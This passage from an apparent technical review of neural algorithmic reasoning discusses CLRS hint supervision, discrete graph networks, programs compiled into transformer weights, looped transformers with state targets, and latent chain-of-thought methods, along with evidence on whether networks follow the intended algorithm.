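| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 40.8 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 |
| Strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another) | 57.6 | 38.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 |

Hint-ReLIC beat ordinary training without hints on 15 of 17 algorithms. Part of its advantage over standard hints comes from extra hints that record each pointer in the reverse direction. Adding only these reversed hints to the standard method raised the heapsort score from 32.1 to 49.1 but lowered the binary search score from 74.6 to 50.4.

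Rodionov and Prokhorenkova reached 98.7 on sorting with a similar loss and no hints, which suggests that the invariance matters more than the order of steps for sorting. But Hint-ReLIC stays well ahead on Floyd–Warshall and strongly connected components, where the algorithm's steps seem to provide information that is hard to recover from the answers.

### The scores in 2026

In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) report an average of 96.6% on the thirty algorithms at 64 nodes, against 82.9% for the best earlier system in their comparison. FloydNet keeps a representation for each pair of nodes instead of each node. It updates the pair (i, k) using the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible j. Part of the gain came from more training data, since FloydNet averaged 90.1% when trained on the benchmark's fixed training set and 96.6% with an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

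That average combines networks trained with and without hints. Hints improved the score on six algorithms, from 75.1 to 100 on depth-first search and by smaller amounts on activity selection and four dynamic programming problems. On others, hints lowered the score sharply, from 94.5 to 24.7 on binary search and from 96.2 to 64.2 on Floyd–Warshall. On nine algorithms, the hint-trained version ran out of memory.

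Depth confounds the comparison, because predicting hints takes so much memory that the networks trained with hints had only 8 layers, while the others had between 32 and 80. Yu and colleagues say their results don't show that hints are intrinsically worse. The benefit of hints for depth-first search also disappeared on random graphs of 160 nodes, where the version without hints scored 60.6 and the version with hints scored 26.4.

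Researchers are still looking for better ways to use hints. For example, *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) masks some of the hints and adds a reconstruction objective. But the highest scores on the benchmark no longer depend on making the network imitate every step.

### What a hint-trained network does when it sorts

Final scores can't show whether a network trained with hints follows them. In September 2026, Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort and recorded the output loss and hint loss separately. Over 1,000 training updates, the output loss fell quickly and stayed low, while the hint loss barely improved. The network predicted a representative hint with low accuracy at all 15 steps of a run on 16 numbers.

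They then took the decoder that produces the network's final answer and applied it to the hidden representations after every earlier step. If the network were following insertion sort, only the first few numbers would be in order after three steps. But of 64 test lists, the number that decoded as fully sorted was already 5 at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

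Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour and interpret it as a shortcut. The evidence that the network isn't faithfully following insertion sort is fairly strong because the two measurements agree. The hidden representations predict the final order well long before they should, and they do poorly at predicting the hints they were trained on. The experiment also used the network's existing decoder unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on what a new probe could learn.

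Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that an early sorted result doesn't show which procedure the network runs instead. They applied the decoder at steps where the network doesn't normally use it, and the network keeps computing after the answer can be decoded. The test doesn't show whether the network uses that early answer in later steps or computes it again. The loss curves cover 1,000 updates, whereas Veličković and colleagues trained for 10,000, so the hint loss might have fallen further with more training.

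Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's hint-trained network settled on its answer more gradually, on lists four times as long. The two results are compatible if the network has learned two loosely connected tasks, producing the answer and imitating the hints. Training on the sum of the losses doesn't force the network to connect them. As a remedy, Mylonas and Spyropoulos propose a network that must pass through discrete states, which changes the architecture as well as the loss.

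### Sequential steps for a parallel network

Insertion sort handles one number at a time because an ordinary program makes one comparison at a time, but a graph network compares all pairs at every step. To sort a list in the CLRS format, each number only has to point to the largest number smaller than itself. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, for example, the 7 should point to the 6 and the 4 to the 3. The network can compute all these pointers at the same time, and the standard processor already takes the largest of a set of messages. In principle, one round of messages is therefore enough to sort a list of any length.

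The hint loss trains the same network to spread the work over 15 steps. At each step, the network has to change a few pointers, copy all the others unchanged and keep the rest of the list unsorted. The output loss rewards any route to the sorted list, including the short one. A network could do well on both losses, but the short route is easier to find and has fewer steps at which something can go wrong.

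Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, conclude that networks learn and execute parallel algorithms much more efficiently than sequential ones. FloydNet's results mostly fit this view. Binary search repeatedly halves a range to avoid checking every element, which doesn't help a network that processes every element anyway. Floyd–Warshall adds one intermediate node at a time, whereas FloydNet uses all of them at once. Although FloydNet combines paths in the way Floyd–Warshall does, it still did much worse when the hints imposed the algorithm's order.

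The order of steps matters in depth-first search because where the search goes next depends on which nodes it has already visited. At 64 nodes, hints helped FloydNet most on this algorithm. Order also matters in dynamic programming, where larger subproblems need the answers to smaller ones. How much hints hurt performance therefore probably depends on how much of the algorithm's order the problem itself requires, but this is hard to confirm from FloydNet's scores alone because its versions also differ in depth.

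Even for an algorithm that has to be sequential, the choice of hints affects what a network learns. The CLRS hints for depth-first search record the predecessor of every node, so the network can retrace its path without storing it in memory. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* reduces most of these hints to information about the current node and gives the network a stack, the kind of memory a recursive program uses, which returns the most recently stored item first. It also stops the network from carrying its hidden representations from step to step, because the network could otherwise store the removed information there. With these changes, the networks generalised to larger graphs considerably better than networks with the standard design.

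### Perfect hints and a wrong rule

Breadth-first search avoids the conflict between sequential targets and parallel networks, because each of its steps is one parallel round of messages. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) shows that a network that predicts every hint for this search may still fail on larger graphs.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained 23 networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, using 6,000 graphs of up to 16 nodes. The test graphs were chains of 64 tightly connected groups with 16 nodes each, so the search needed 77 steps on average to reach the far end. Seventeen networks were perfect on these chains. The other six failed, even though they reproduced every hint on every training graph. One of the six ran the search correctly until step 16, when it began to mark nodes as reached too early,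 and by step 17 it had marked all 1,024. They call this a premature flood.

The experimenters traced the cause by intervening on the trained networks. Each node's inputs included its number of neighbours, which breadth-first search doesn't need. On the chains, this number was at least as high as the highest value in training, and it gradually pushed the hidden representations towards "reached". When the experimenters set that input to a typical value without changing the weights, all the networks became exact on every test set. Resetting the hidden representations every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, repaired five of the six. The hints were correct and the networks predicted them, but the hidden representations were also affected by the number of neighbours, which no hint described.

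In 99% of the training graphs, the search reached every node within five steps, so a slow drift never had time to cause an error that training would correct. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set eliminated the failures, as did removing the unnecessary input. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied only this algorithm, but the problem isn't confined to their design. They also used the code and data of SALSA-CLRS, a version of the benchmark for larger and sparser graphs, to train models that don't receive the number of neighbours as an input. Among the runs that fitted the search well at 16 nodes, 3 of 7 for one model and 1 of 10 for another still flooded on the long chains. Those runs flooded at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense chains, never before step 18, and the cause is unknown. None of the 6,000 training graphs was more than eight steps deep.

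## Restricting the state or writing the algorithm into the weights

The floods in breadth-first search built up over many steps in the hidden representations that the network carried forward. One remedy is to carry forward only the predicted hints. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set the hidden representations to zero before every step, in both training and testing, all 23 networks ran the search perfectly on the long chains. But on random graphs of 800 nodes, these networks got only 69% of the search's pointers right, probably because the number of neighbours still distorted individual steps. Resetting the hidden representations keeps them from drifting over many steps, but each step still has to work on inputs unlike the training data.

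A small discrete state helps with both problems. If each node has to end every step in one of a few allowed states, rounding to an allowed state removes any drift too small to change which state is chosen. If the messages between nodes also come from a finite set, there are only a limited number of combinations of a node's state and an incoming message. Small graphs can contain all of these combinations, so a graph of 1,600 nodes takes more steps but adds no new combinations.

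### Keeping the numbers out of the state

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) restricts every node and edge to a fixed set of states. At each step, a node receives one message through hard attention, which puts all its weight on a single sender however large the graph is. The network computes a new state from the node's old state and the message, then rounds it to one of the fixed states.

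Rounding makes training difficult because a small change in the weights usually leaves the rounded state unchanged, so the gradient is zero. During training, the network therefore gives each option a share instead of picking one, and a falling temperature gradually shifts the shares toward the highest-scoring option. At the initial temperature of 3, two options with scores of 1 and 0 get shares of about 0.58 and 0.42. At the final temperature of 0.01, the first option's share is almost exactly 1.

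Edge lengths and distances don't fit into a few states, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova store them separately. These numbers influence the network only by breaking ties between equally favoured messages, for example in favour of the smallest distance. The network can change them only by switching fixed operations on or off: keep a number, add 1 to it, or pass it along. Suppose a node at distance 5 has an edge of length 2. If the node passes its number to the edge and the edge keeps its own, ordinary arithmetic adds the two, and the edge holds 7. At the next step, the edge passes the 7 to the node at its other end, where it replaces the old number.

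They trained on hints from graphs of at most 16 nodes. The table gives the percentage correct on graphs of 1,600 nodes, averaged over five runs, and includes a pointer graph network for comparison.

| Task | Pointer graph network, nodes correct | Pointer graph network, whole graphs correct | Discrete network, whole graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 23.1 | 0 | 100 |
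| Shortest paths (Dijkstra's algorithm) | 84.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Cheapest connecting tree (Prim's algorithm) | 66.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Independent set (nodes with no edges between them) | 98.9 | 5.2 | 100 |
| Eccentricity (distance to the farthest node) | – | 83.0 | 100 |

Without the rounding, their network did no better than the continuous ones. A single network trained on all six tasks also scored perfectly.

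Because the possible states and messages are finite, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could list every combination of them and confirm that the trained network moves to the correct next state each time. They also checked that its attention uses the numbers only to break ties. Together these checks guarantee that the trained network follows the algorithm on a graph of any size, which test scores can't do. The guarantee covers only the networks they checked, so another training run could still produce an incorrect one. The experimenters also supply the number of steps. The restrictions also prevent a node from averaging over its neighbours in one step, because it receives one message at a time.

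### One insertion, step by step

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this approach to insertion sort after finding that the CLRS baseline finished sorting lists far too early. Their network, Discrete Neural Insertion Sort, arranges the list positions in a chain, so a number can move only one place per step. Each step of the reference algorithm is a single comparison, whereas the CLRS hints record a whole insertion at once.

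Each position has one of six roles, which the network stores as four bits. The two positions being compared are "left" (1000) and "right" (0001), and the number being inserted is always in the right one. "Start" (0100) marks where the current insertion began, so at the first comparison one position is both start and right (0101). "Next" (0010) marks where the following insertion will begin, and all other positions have the code 0000. On the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, inserting the 3 takes three steps.

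| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6, left | 3, start and right | 7, next |
| After step 1 | 2 | 4, left | 3, right | 6, start | 7, next |
| After step 2 | 2, left | 3, right | 4 | 6, start | 7, next |
| After step 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6, left | 7, start and right |

The network never learns to compare numbers. Ordinary code attaches a bit to each link of the chain, in each direction, which is 1 if the sender's number is larger than the receiver's. At step 1, the bit from the 6 to the 3 is 1. A learned gate on each link then determines whether the receiver takes the sender's number:

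new value = Σ (gate × neighbour's value) + (1 − Σ gate) × old value

Both gates between positions 3 and 4 open, so position 3 takes the 3 and position 4 takes the 6. All the other gates stay closed, which leaves the other numbers in place. The network separately moves the left and right roles one place to the left. Step 2 does the same with the 4 and the 3.

At step 3, the 2 is smaller than the 3, so no gate opens and the insertion ends. Position 5 now has to change from "next" to "start and right", but the comparison that ended the insertion took place at positions 1 and 2. A message passed along the chain would need several steps to reach position 5. The design therefore adds a global node, which uses attention to gather information from every link and sends a summary to all positions within the same step.

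Training uses the correct next roles and values as targets. A third loss trains a readout from the global node to predict whether the current insertion continues or ends. Teacher forcing supplies the correct state at every training step.

After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, with every role correct. A random list of 128 numbers needs about 4,060 swaps on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16, so even a very low error rate would have caused mistakes in many of the longer lists.

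When the global node had no loss of its own, the network sorted 0% of lists at every length, including 16. Mylonas and Spyropoulos had expected the losses on roles and values to be enough, since the global node already receives all the information it needs. Training did not teach the network to use that information, even though the task required it. The score doesn't measure how much of the procedure the network had learned, because one wrong transition can spoil a list.

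### How much did the network learn?

The designers supplied the chain, the comparisons, the roles, the form of the swap and the correct result of every step. The network learned when to open the gates, how to detect the end of an insertion and which role follows which, all rules that a programmer could write in a few lines. The perfect scores are good evidence that training can find exact rules under these conditions, but weak evidence that it could discover insertion sort.

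They also fall short of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's guarantee. The network uses ordinary attention, and its global node has to select the relevant links from 254 at length 128, up from 30 at length 16. Attention could still become too diffuse on much longer lists, regardless of the score at length 128.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried training networks without hints on breadth-first search, which needs only two node states and two edge states. None of the networks reached a perfect validation score. The best ones used their states to number the layers of nodes around the starting point, so a network with k states made errors at distances greater than k. Making the states discrete wasn't enough to produce the general algorithm, because the extra states allowed a solution tied to the sizes seen in training.

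Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, got much further without supplying internal states. Their controllers are small networks with a memory that move around an unbounded grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They were trained on what an expert program reads, writes and does next, but not on the program's internal state. After training on 250 demonstrations of decimal addition with at most three digits, several controllers could add 5,000-digit numbers. Adding two numbers that each consist of 5,000 nines takes about 50 million steps, and the successful controllers got every step right.

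To inspect a trained controller, Papazov and colleagues grouped its hidden representations into a finite set of states and proved that the extracted procedure is equivalent to the expert's. The proof extends to the network itself only if its hidden representations keep fitting those groups, an assumption they support with tests. They also constructed a faulty 14-state procedure for binary addition that matches every demonstration up to the training length but stops too early on longer inputs. Most of the trained controllers large enough to represent this procedure still learned one that kept working on longer inputs. Why training tends to produce the better solution is still unknown.

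This reduces what people have to specify, because the controller finds its own states. However, the demonstrations still include every mark on the page and every movement, and for binary addition the controller has to recover only the expert's 11 internal states.

### Compiling a program into weights

Neural compilation translates a program directly into a network's weights, with no training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the layers of a transformer. The compiler first determines which operations depend on which and what values each variable can take. It then turns each operation into an attention layer or a layer that works on each position separately, and arranges these layers in order. Finally, it gives each variable its own dimensions in the hidden representation and outputs the weights.

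Tracr's sorting program suits a transformer better than insertion sort does. For each number in the list, the first attention layer and the layer after it count how many other numbers are smaller. For 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the counts are 0, 2, 3, 1 and 4, which are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from 0. A second attention layer then moves each number to that position.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools, because a compiled network comes with a known explanation that a tool should recover. To make compiled networks more compact, they also froze the weights and trained only a matrix that compresses the hidden representations into fewer dimensions, using one loss for the output and another for differences from the original network at every layer. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a similarity of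 about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original had a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. The compressed network may well run the same algorithm, but anyone reading its representations with the original labels would misinterpret them.

*ALTA*, by Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), adds support for loops and uses compiled programs to study what training fails to learn. One of its tasks is parity, which asks whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A sequential program passes a running answer from each position to the next, one layer at a time. A parallel program counts all the ones at once and looks up whether the total is odd. Both programs always give the correct answer when compiled.

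A network can learn all of the sequential program's rules from lists of up to 20 digits, provided that the program identifies neighbours by relative position, but the parallel program's lookup table needs a new entry for every total above 20. Shaw and colleagues trained networks on hints from each program and tested them on lists of 21 to 40 digits. The network trained on the sequential program's hints worked at every length, but the one trained on the parallel program's hints failed when a list had more ones than any training list. Networks trained only on answers failed in the same way. The sequential program needs 7 rules and the parallel one 31, so training on answers alone seems to have favoured fewer layers over fewer rules.

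Hints worked well here, but the network had little left to learn from them. Shaw and colleagues compiled the attention layers and trained only the layers that process each position separately, with a target for every variable, so the network could reach the answer only by following the specified algorithm.

The gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns also appeared on SCAN, a task of turning commands into actions. A compiled program solved every example, using up to 512 layers on the longest. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers in the ordinary way, but these generalised poorly, and adding layers didn't help.

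### Learned and compiled networks compared

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) extended neural compilation to graph networks. In its compiled network for Bellman–Ford, each node's hidden representation holds four numbers: the node's distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its label. Attention selects the reached neighbour that offers the shortest total distance, and the update adds the length of the edge. The network needs only about 500 weights. Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled breadth-first search in a similar way, but did not compile depth-first search.

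They then trained ordinary graph attention networks on all three algorithms, with and without hints, which they call traces. The table gives average scores on graphs larger than those in training, with the best run in brackets. A compiled network scores 100% by construction.

| Algorithm | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8 (99.7) | 98.7 (100) |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6 (92.2) | 90.1 (91.8) |
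| Depth-first search | 11.8 (21.0) | 16.5 (20.6) |

For the first two algorithms, the averages with hints include runs with less favourable settings, so they overstate the harm from hints. But there is no sign that hints helped.

Saldyt and Kambhampati measure faithfulness, meaning how closely a network's internal workings resemble the algorithm's, by how accurately the network predicts the hints at each step and how closely its attention matches the algorithm's. On both measures, the networks trained on breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford resembled the algorithm somewhat in the early steps and then diverged. Faithfulness was not strongly related to accuracy. Saldyt and Kambhampati conclude that even when training supplies the hints, networks don't really use them "in the intended way".

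Both measures can fail to recognize a network that executes the algorithm faithfully. Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge that a network good at breadth-first search may still track which nodes it has reached, in a form the hint decoder fails to read. A network whose attention differs from the compiled version could also be running the search in another valid way. Neither measure alters a hidden value to see whether the output changes accordingly. So the evidence against faithful execution is only suggestive, though it agrees with what Mylonas and Spyropoulos found for sorting.

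### Which algorithms can a network learn?

To explain the low scores on depth-first search, Saldyt and Kambhampati propose the NC-learnability hypothesis, which they call preliminary. It says that training by small weight adjustments works best for algorithms in NC, the class of problems that many processors working together can solve in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size. Breadth-first search is in this class, and researchers conjecture that depth-first search isn't.

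Depth-first search also has longer and more complicated hints, so two controls tested whether these caused its low score. Recording breadth-first search one neighbour at a time made its hints much longer, but its score stayed high at 92.9%. Cutting the hints for depth-first search down to the kinds of information used for breadth-first search left its score at 11.7%. These results make the length and complexity of the hints unlikely explanations. However, depth-first search still requires remembering a path and retracing it, which may be hard to learn for reasons other than being sequential.

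The parity results and Engelmayer and colleagues' work on parallel algorithms fit the hypothesis. But Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network learned depth-first search perfectly, so the difficulty depends on the network's design as well as the algorithm. The hypothesis is therefore too strong as a limit on what training can achieve, though it plausibly describes a tendency of ordinary networks under ordinary training.

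Even for parallel algorithms, training can fail to find a solution that compilation proves to exist. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks as small as the compiled ones from 1,024 random starting points. With design changes that make Bellman–Ford easier to express, the average score was 74.4% and the best was 88.8%. When they started from the compiled weights, which solve the task perfectly, further training lowered the average scores to 81% and 82% on the two algorithms, and the results varied widely with the order of the training data.

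Compiled components may still help a larger network learn. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) found that networks with a directly programmed part learned faster than ordinary networks with the same number of trainable weights. Recent projects also write exact components into existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists a processor compiled into Qwen3.5-4B and a file system among the examples. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) explains that Tracr's method doesn't transfer directly because it assumes features that modern language models lack, such as absolute position labels and unnormalised hidden representations. That project instead designs circuits to fit the pretrained model and inserts them without training. The inserted circuit follows a known program, but the rest of the model still computes what it learned in its original training.

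## Supervising hidden states in transformers and language models

Compiling a program into a transformer fixes its steps before any training. A designer can instead train the transformer as usual and add a loss that trains its hidden representations to follow the states of a reference algorithm, as CLRS hints do for graph networks. It is less clear where a transformer should represent those states, because an algorithm can take any number of steps while an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

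Researchers have matched the algorithm's states to a network's hidden representations in three places. A small head can predict the state from chosen layers at each operation in the input. In a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, each pass can correspond to one step of the algorithm. A language model can also produce a series of hidden vectors before it answers, and a decoder must turn each vector into a written step.

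These methods all set targets for a model's hidden representations, and they can train a model that writes only its answer. In training on written reasoning, known as chain of thought, the model instead writes out its intermediate steps, and the loss compares the text with a correct solution. Later steps can draw on this text because it becomes part of the model's input, but the loss sets no targets for the hidden representations that produced it.

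### Reading the state from chosen layers

Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, added prediction heads to small transformers. In their main task, Folding, the network receives a list of folds in a square sheet of paper and the place where someone punches through the folded stack. It has to name the cells of the original sheet that end up with holes. The state after each fold describes how the layers of paper lie on top of one another. The added loss is

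state loss = average over layers and steps of D(g(h), Φ(S))

where h is the hidden representation at one operation, g is the head that reads it, Φ(S) is the correct state in numerical form and D is a measure of distance.

The networks trained on one to four folds and were tested on five to eight. A longer list of folds uses input positions that did not appear in training, which is a problem for absolute position encodings because they give each position its own label. Rotary encodings instead make attention depend on the distance between two positions. Gokul and Meher trained networks with each kind of encoding, with and without the state loss. They repeated this on GridShift, where the network tracks marked cells while the rows and columns of a grid shift. The table gives the share of answers that were completely correct.

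| Test | Absolute positions, no state loss | Rotary positions, no state loss | Absolute positions, state loss | Rotary positions, state loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, 1–4 folds | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.985 |
| Folding, 5–8 folds | 0.021 | 0.651 | 0.026 | 0.667 |
| Folding, larger sheet | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Folding, 5–8 folds and larger sheet | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
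| GridShift, 5–8 shifts | 0.093 | 0.575 | 0.063 | 0.598 |

Gokul and Meher report recovering performance (59.8% and 66.7%) in tests with more operations, using networks that had both rotary positions and state supervision. Their abstract instead credits rotary positions with the first figure, as recovery on longer inputs, and state supervision with the second, as recovery at greater depths. On Folding, rotary positions alone raised the score at unseen depths from 0.021 to 0.651, and state supervision added only 0.016. Nothing helped much with larger sheets.

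Gokul and Meher also argue that the targets have to be the exact states. They trained five kinds of control network, one without the state loss but for longer, and the others with random, corrupted, shuffled or scrambled targets. All did far worse than the full method, but according to an appendix, they all used absolute positions while the full method used rotary ones. The state loss scores about as low as the controls when it also uses absolute positions, so the comparison is not evidence that exact targets matter. The most informative control rearranges the coordinates of each state by a fixed rule, which keeps all the information but destroys its layout. Gokul and Meher concede that this control matches the exact targets when both use absolute positions. A fair test would be to run it with rotary positions.

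Some evidence suggests that the state loss helps larger networks. In networks with 26 million parameters, it raised the score at unseen depths from 54.6% to 62.8% and helped in all five runs, but it made almost no difference in networks with 3.5 or 11 million. Applying the loss to more of the procedure seems to matter little. In a single exploratory run, networks scored 9.9% on unfamiliar inputs with targets at every step, 10.1% with a target at one step per program and 9.5% with none.

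Gokul and Meher also tested whether the network uses the state that the head reads. They deleted eight directions in the final layer from which a probe could read the state. This didn't reduce accuracy, whereas deleting the eight directions along which the representation varies most reduced it by 15 percentage points. They then edited the hidden representation to match the state of a different program, but the network never gave that program's answer in 200 attempts. These tests provide no evidence that the network uses the state, but they don't rule it out, because the editing method may have been inadequate, as Gokul and Meher acknowledge.

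The state loss made the hidden representation move more smoothly from one operation to the next. Relative to the representations' normal spread, the average movement was 0.45 with the state loss and absolute positions, and 1.36 with rotary positions alone. Yet the network trained with the state loss solved 2.6% of the deeper Folding problems, while the rotary-only network solved 65.1%. Smooth movement between operations therefore does not reliably indicate whether the network can continue the computation.

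### One pass for each step

A looped transformer fits an algorithm's steps more naturally because, like the graph networks trained on CLRS, it can run more passes on a longer problem. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this ability in *PAR* to train what they call progress-aligned recurrence. They divided the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, into three groups of eight. The first group processes the input once, the middle group runs repeatedly, and the last group can produce an answer after any pass of the middle group.

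Their main task describes five boxes that each hold one item, followed by a series of moves that may swap the contents of two boxes. Suppose boxes 1, 2 and 3 hold a key, a coin and a ring, and the moves swap boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3. If the question is about box 3, the correct answers after the three moves are the ring, the key and the coin. Progress-aligned recurrence trains the first pass to predict the ring, the second the key and the third the coin. In general, the loss is

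loss = Σₖ −log pₖ(zₖ)

where zₖ is the correct answer after the first k moves and pₖ is the probability that the network gives it after pass k. To save memory, training computes this loss only over the last eight passes of each run. If every pass had to predict the final answer instead, the first pass would have to name the coin before the network had worked through the moves.

After each pass, Wang and colleagues also rescale every token's hidden representation to the size it had after the first pass. Otherwise, its size can drift over hundreds of passes until the repeated layers no longer work as they did in training. To separate the effects of the targets and the rescaling, they trained networks on up to 16 moves and tested them on 256. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each training run. Guessing would score 20%.

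| | Only the final answer as target, after the last pass | State after k moves as target for pass k |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 15 | 20 |
| Rescaling | 26, 19, 36 | 100, 100, 99 |

At this length, the model did no better than guessing when trained with state targets but no rescaling, and barely better with rescaling but no state targets. This is much stronger evidence for state supervision than ORION provides, because the targets make a large difference once rescaling is applied.

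In a harder version, the networks trained on up to 32 moves and had to give the contents of all five boxes. At 512 moves, they averaged 95.5% accuracy over six runs. The published score for an earlier looped design is 55.7%. The same language model trained to write out every state scored 100% at 32 moves, but only 35.6% at 64 and 0.8% at 512. So a model can write correct steps at the lengths it was trained on and still fail on longer sequences.

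The network also has to stop at the right time, because its answer deteriorates a few passes after the last move. Wang and colleagues trained it to predict after each pass whether it had finished. Stopping when it predicted it had finished, the network scored 92.9% at 512 moves, compared with 93.2% when they supplied the correct number of passes.

The method can work without labelled states. The first k moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so the network's own answer to that shorter problem can serve as the target for pass k. The best version, trained with only final answers as labels on problems of at most 16 moves, reached 85% accuracy on problems of 256 moves.

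A network limited to one pass scores at chance on 32 moves, so later passes probably build on what earlier ones computed rather than working out the state from the beginning. We can't tell from the scores which part of the hidden representation carries that information forward, because each pass sends the representations of all the tokens to the next, while the loss applies to only one position.

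Larger models learned the procedure less reliably. For Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the best run scored 100% at 256 moves, but the averages over three runs were 72%, 58% and 81%. The starting network also mattered. When Wang and colleagues started from one that already solved short problems in one pass, it kept that solution despite the new targets and failed on problems slightly longer than those in training.

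The method also failed to help with graph reachability, which asks whether one node can be reached from another. Progress-aligned networks stopped working at 2.6 times the training depth, compared with 3.3 times for networks trained only on the answer after the last pass. Wang and colleagues explain that the search expands in parallel, so no pass has a single correct state. This resembles the mixed results with CLRS hints, where imposing an order seemed to help mainly when the problem required one.

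### Hidden thoughts that a decoder writes out

For ordinary language models, the reference procedure is often a worked solution in text. The model writes this solution one token at a time, which is slow. Latent reasoning replaces the text with a few hidden vectors, often called latent thoughts. In Coconut, an early latent reasoning method, the model feeds its last hidden representation back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. A later method, CODI, also trains the model to match a hidden representation from a version of itself that reasons in text. Neither method specifies which latent thought should hold which step of the solution.

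Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, added that specification. During training, a second language model receives only the k-th latent thought and has to write the k-th step of the solution, such as 12 × 3 = 36. The loss is

total loss = λ₁ Σₖ −log p(stepₖ | thoughtₖ) + λ₂ × answer loss

The gradient passes through the decoder into the thoughts, so training pushes each thought to contain its own step. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, so the model runs as fast as it would without step supervision.

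Wei and colleagues trained models on arithmetic word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems of the same kind.

| Model | Latent method | Without step supervision | With step supervision | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
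| LLaMA 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

Step supervision also made training more stable. When Wei and colleagues gave Coconut five latent thoughts, accuracy collapsed to 12.5% in one case. The thoughts had become nearly identical and had lost most of the information about which operation to perform. With step supervision, training remained stable at eight latent thoughts.

A successor, LOTUS, closes most of the remaining gap to written reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) gives the model six blocks of 25 hidden positions, one block for each step of the solution, and runs them all through the model together repeatedly. After the last pass, each position is trained to predict one token of the written solution through the model's ordinary output layer. On a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 63.3% with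 supervision on the answer alone and 70.0% with the step targets, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning. The reasoning phase was 2.5 times faster than writing the steps.

How much of the solution can be read from a model's thoughts depends on the method used to read them. In LOTUS, the output layer's top choice is the correct token 70.9% of the time. Fan and colleagues also trained a version with a decoder, as in SIM-CoT, and its answers were just as accurate (69.9%). The decoder produced the correct tokens 64.5% of the time, but applying only its last layer directly to the hidden positions recovered 12.4%. A researcher who used only this direct readout might wrongly conclude that the model's thoughts contained little of the solution.

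### Are the thoughts necessary?

Like a hint loss, the step loss rewards the model for encoding information about the steps, whether or not it uses that information. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes this kind of supervision from training the thoughts so far to predict the remaining steps. Predicting the remaining steps connects the thoughts to what should follow, but it still doesn't test whether the answer depends on them.

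*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making trained models answer with fewer latent thoughts, or none. On arithmetic problems, accuracy generally fell, although CODI still got about 30% right with no thoughts. On a set of logic puzzles with two possible answers, most methods did almost as well without any thoughts. SIM-CoT was among them, even though it was trained with a written step as the target for each thought.

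The exception was CoLaR, which trains each thought to match the average representation of several consecutive tokens of written reasoning. Without its thoughts, CoLaR scored almost zero on arithmetic and about 50% on the puzzles, the same as guessing. Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but makes it harder for a thought to represent several possible steps at once. The SIM-CoT result complicates the first claim, because the model found a shortcut on the puzzles despite strong supervision.

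Cui and colleagues also added very strong noise to the latent thoughts, with similar results. Adding the same noise to the last token of written reasoning before the answer reduced accuracy to almost zero. Noise this strong might disrupt a model even if it wasn't using the thoughts, so a drop in accuracy is only moderate evidence that it was. Unchanged accuracy is stronger evidence that the model didn't need them.

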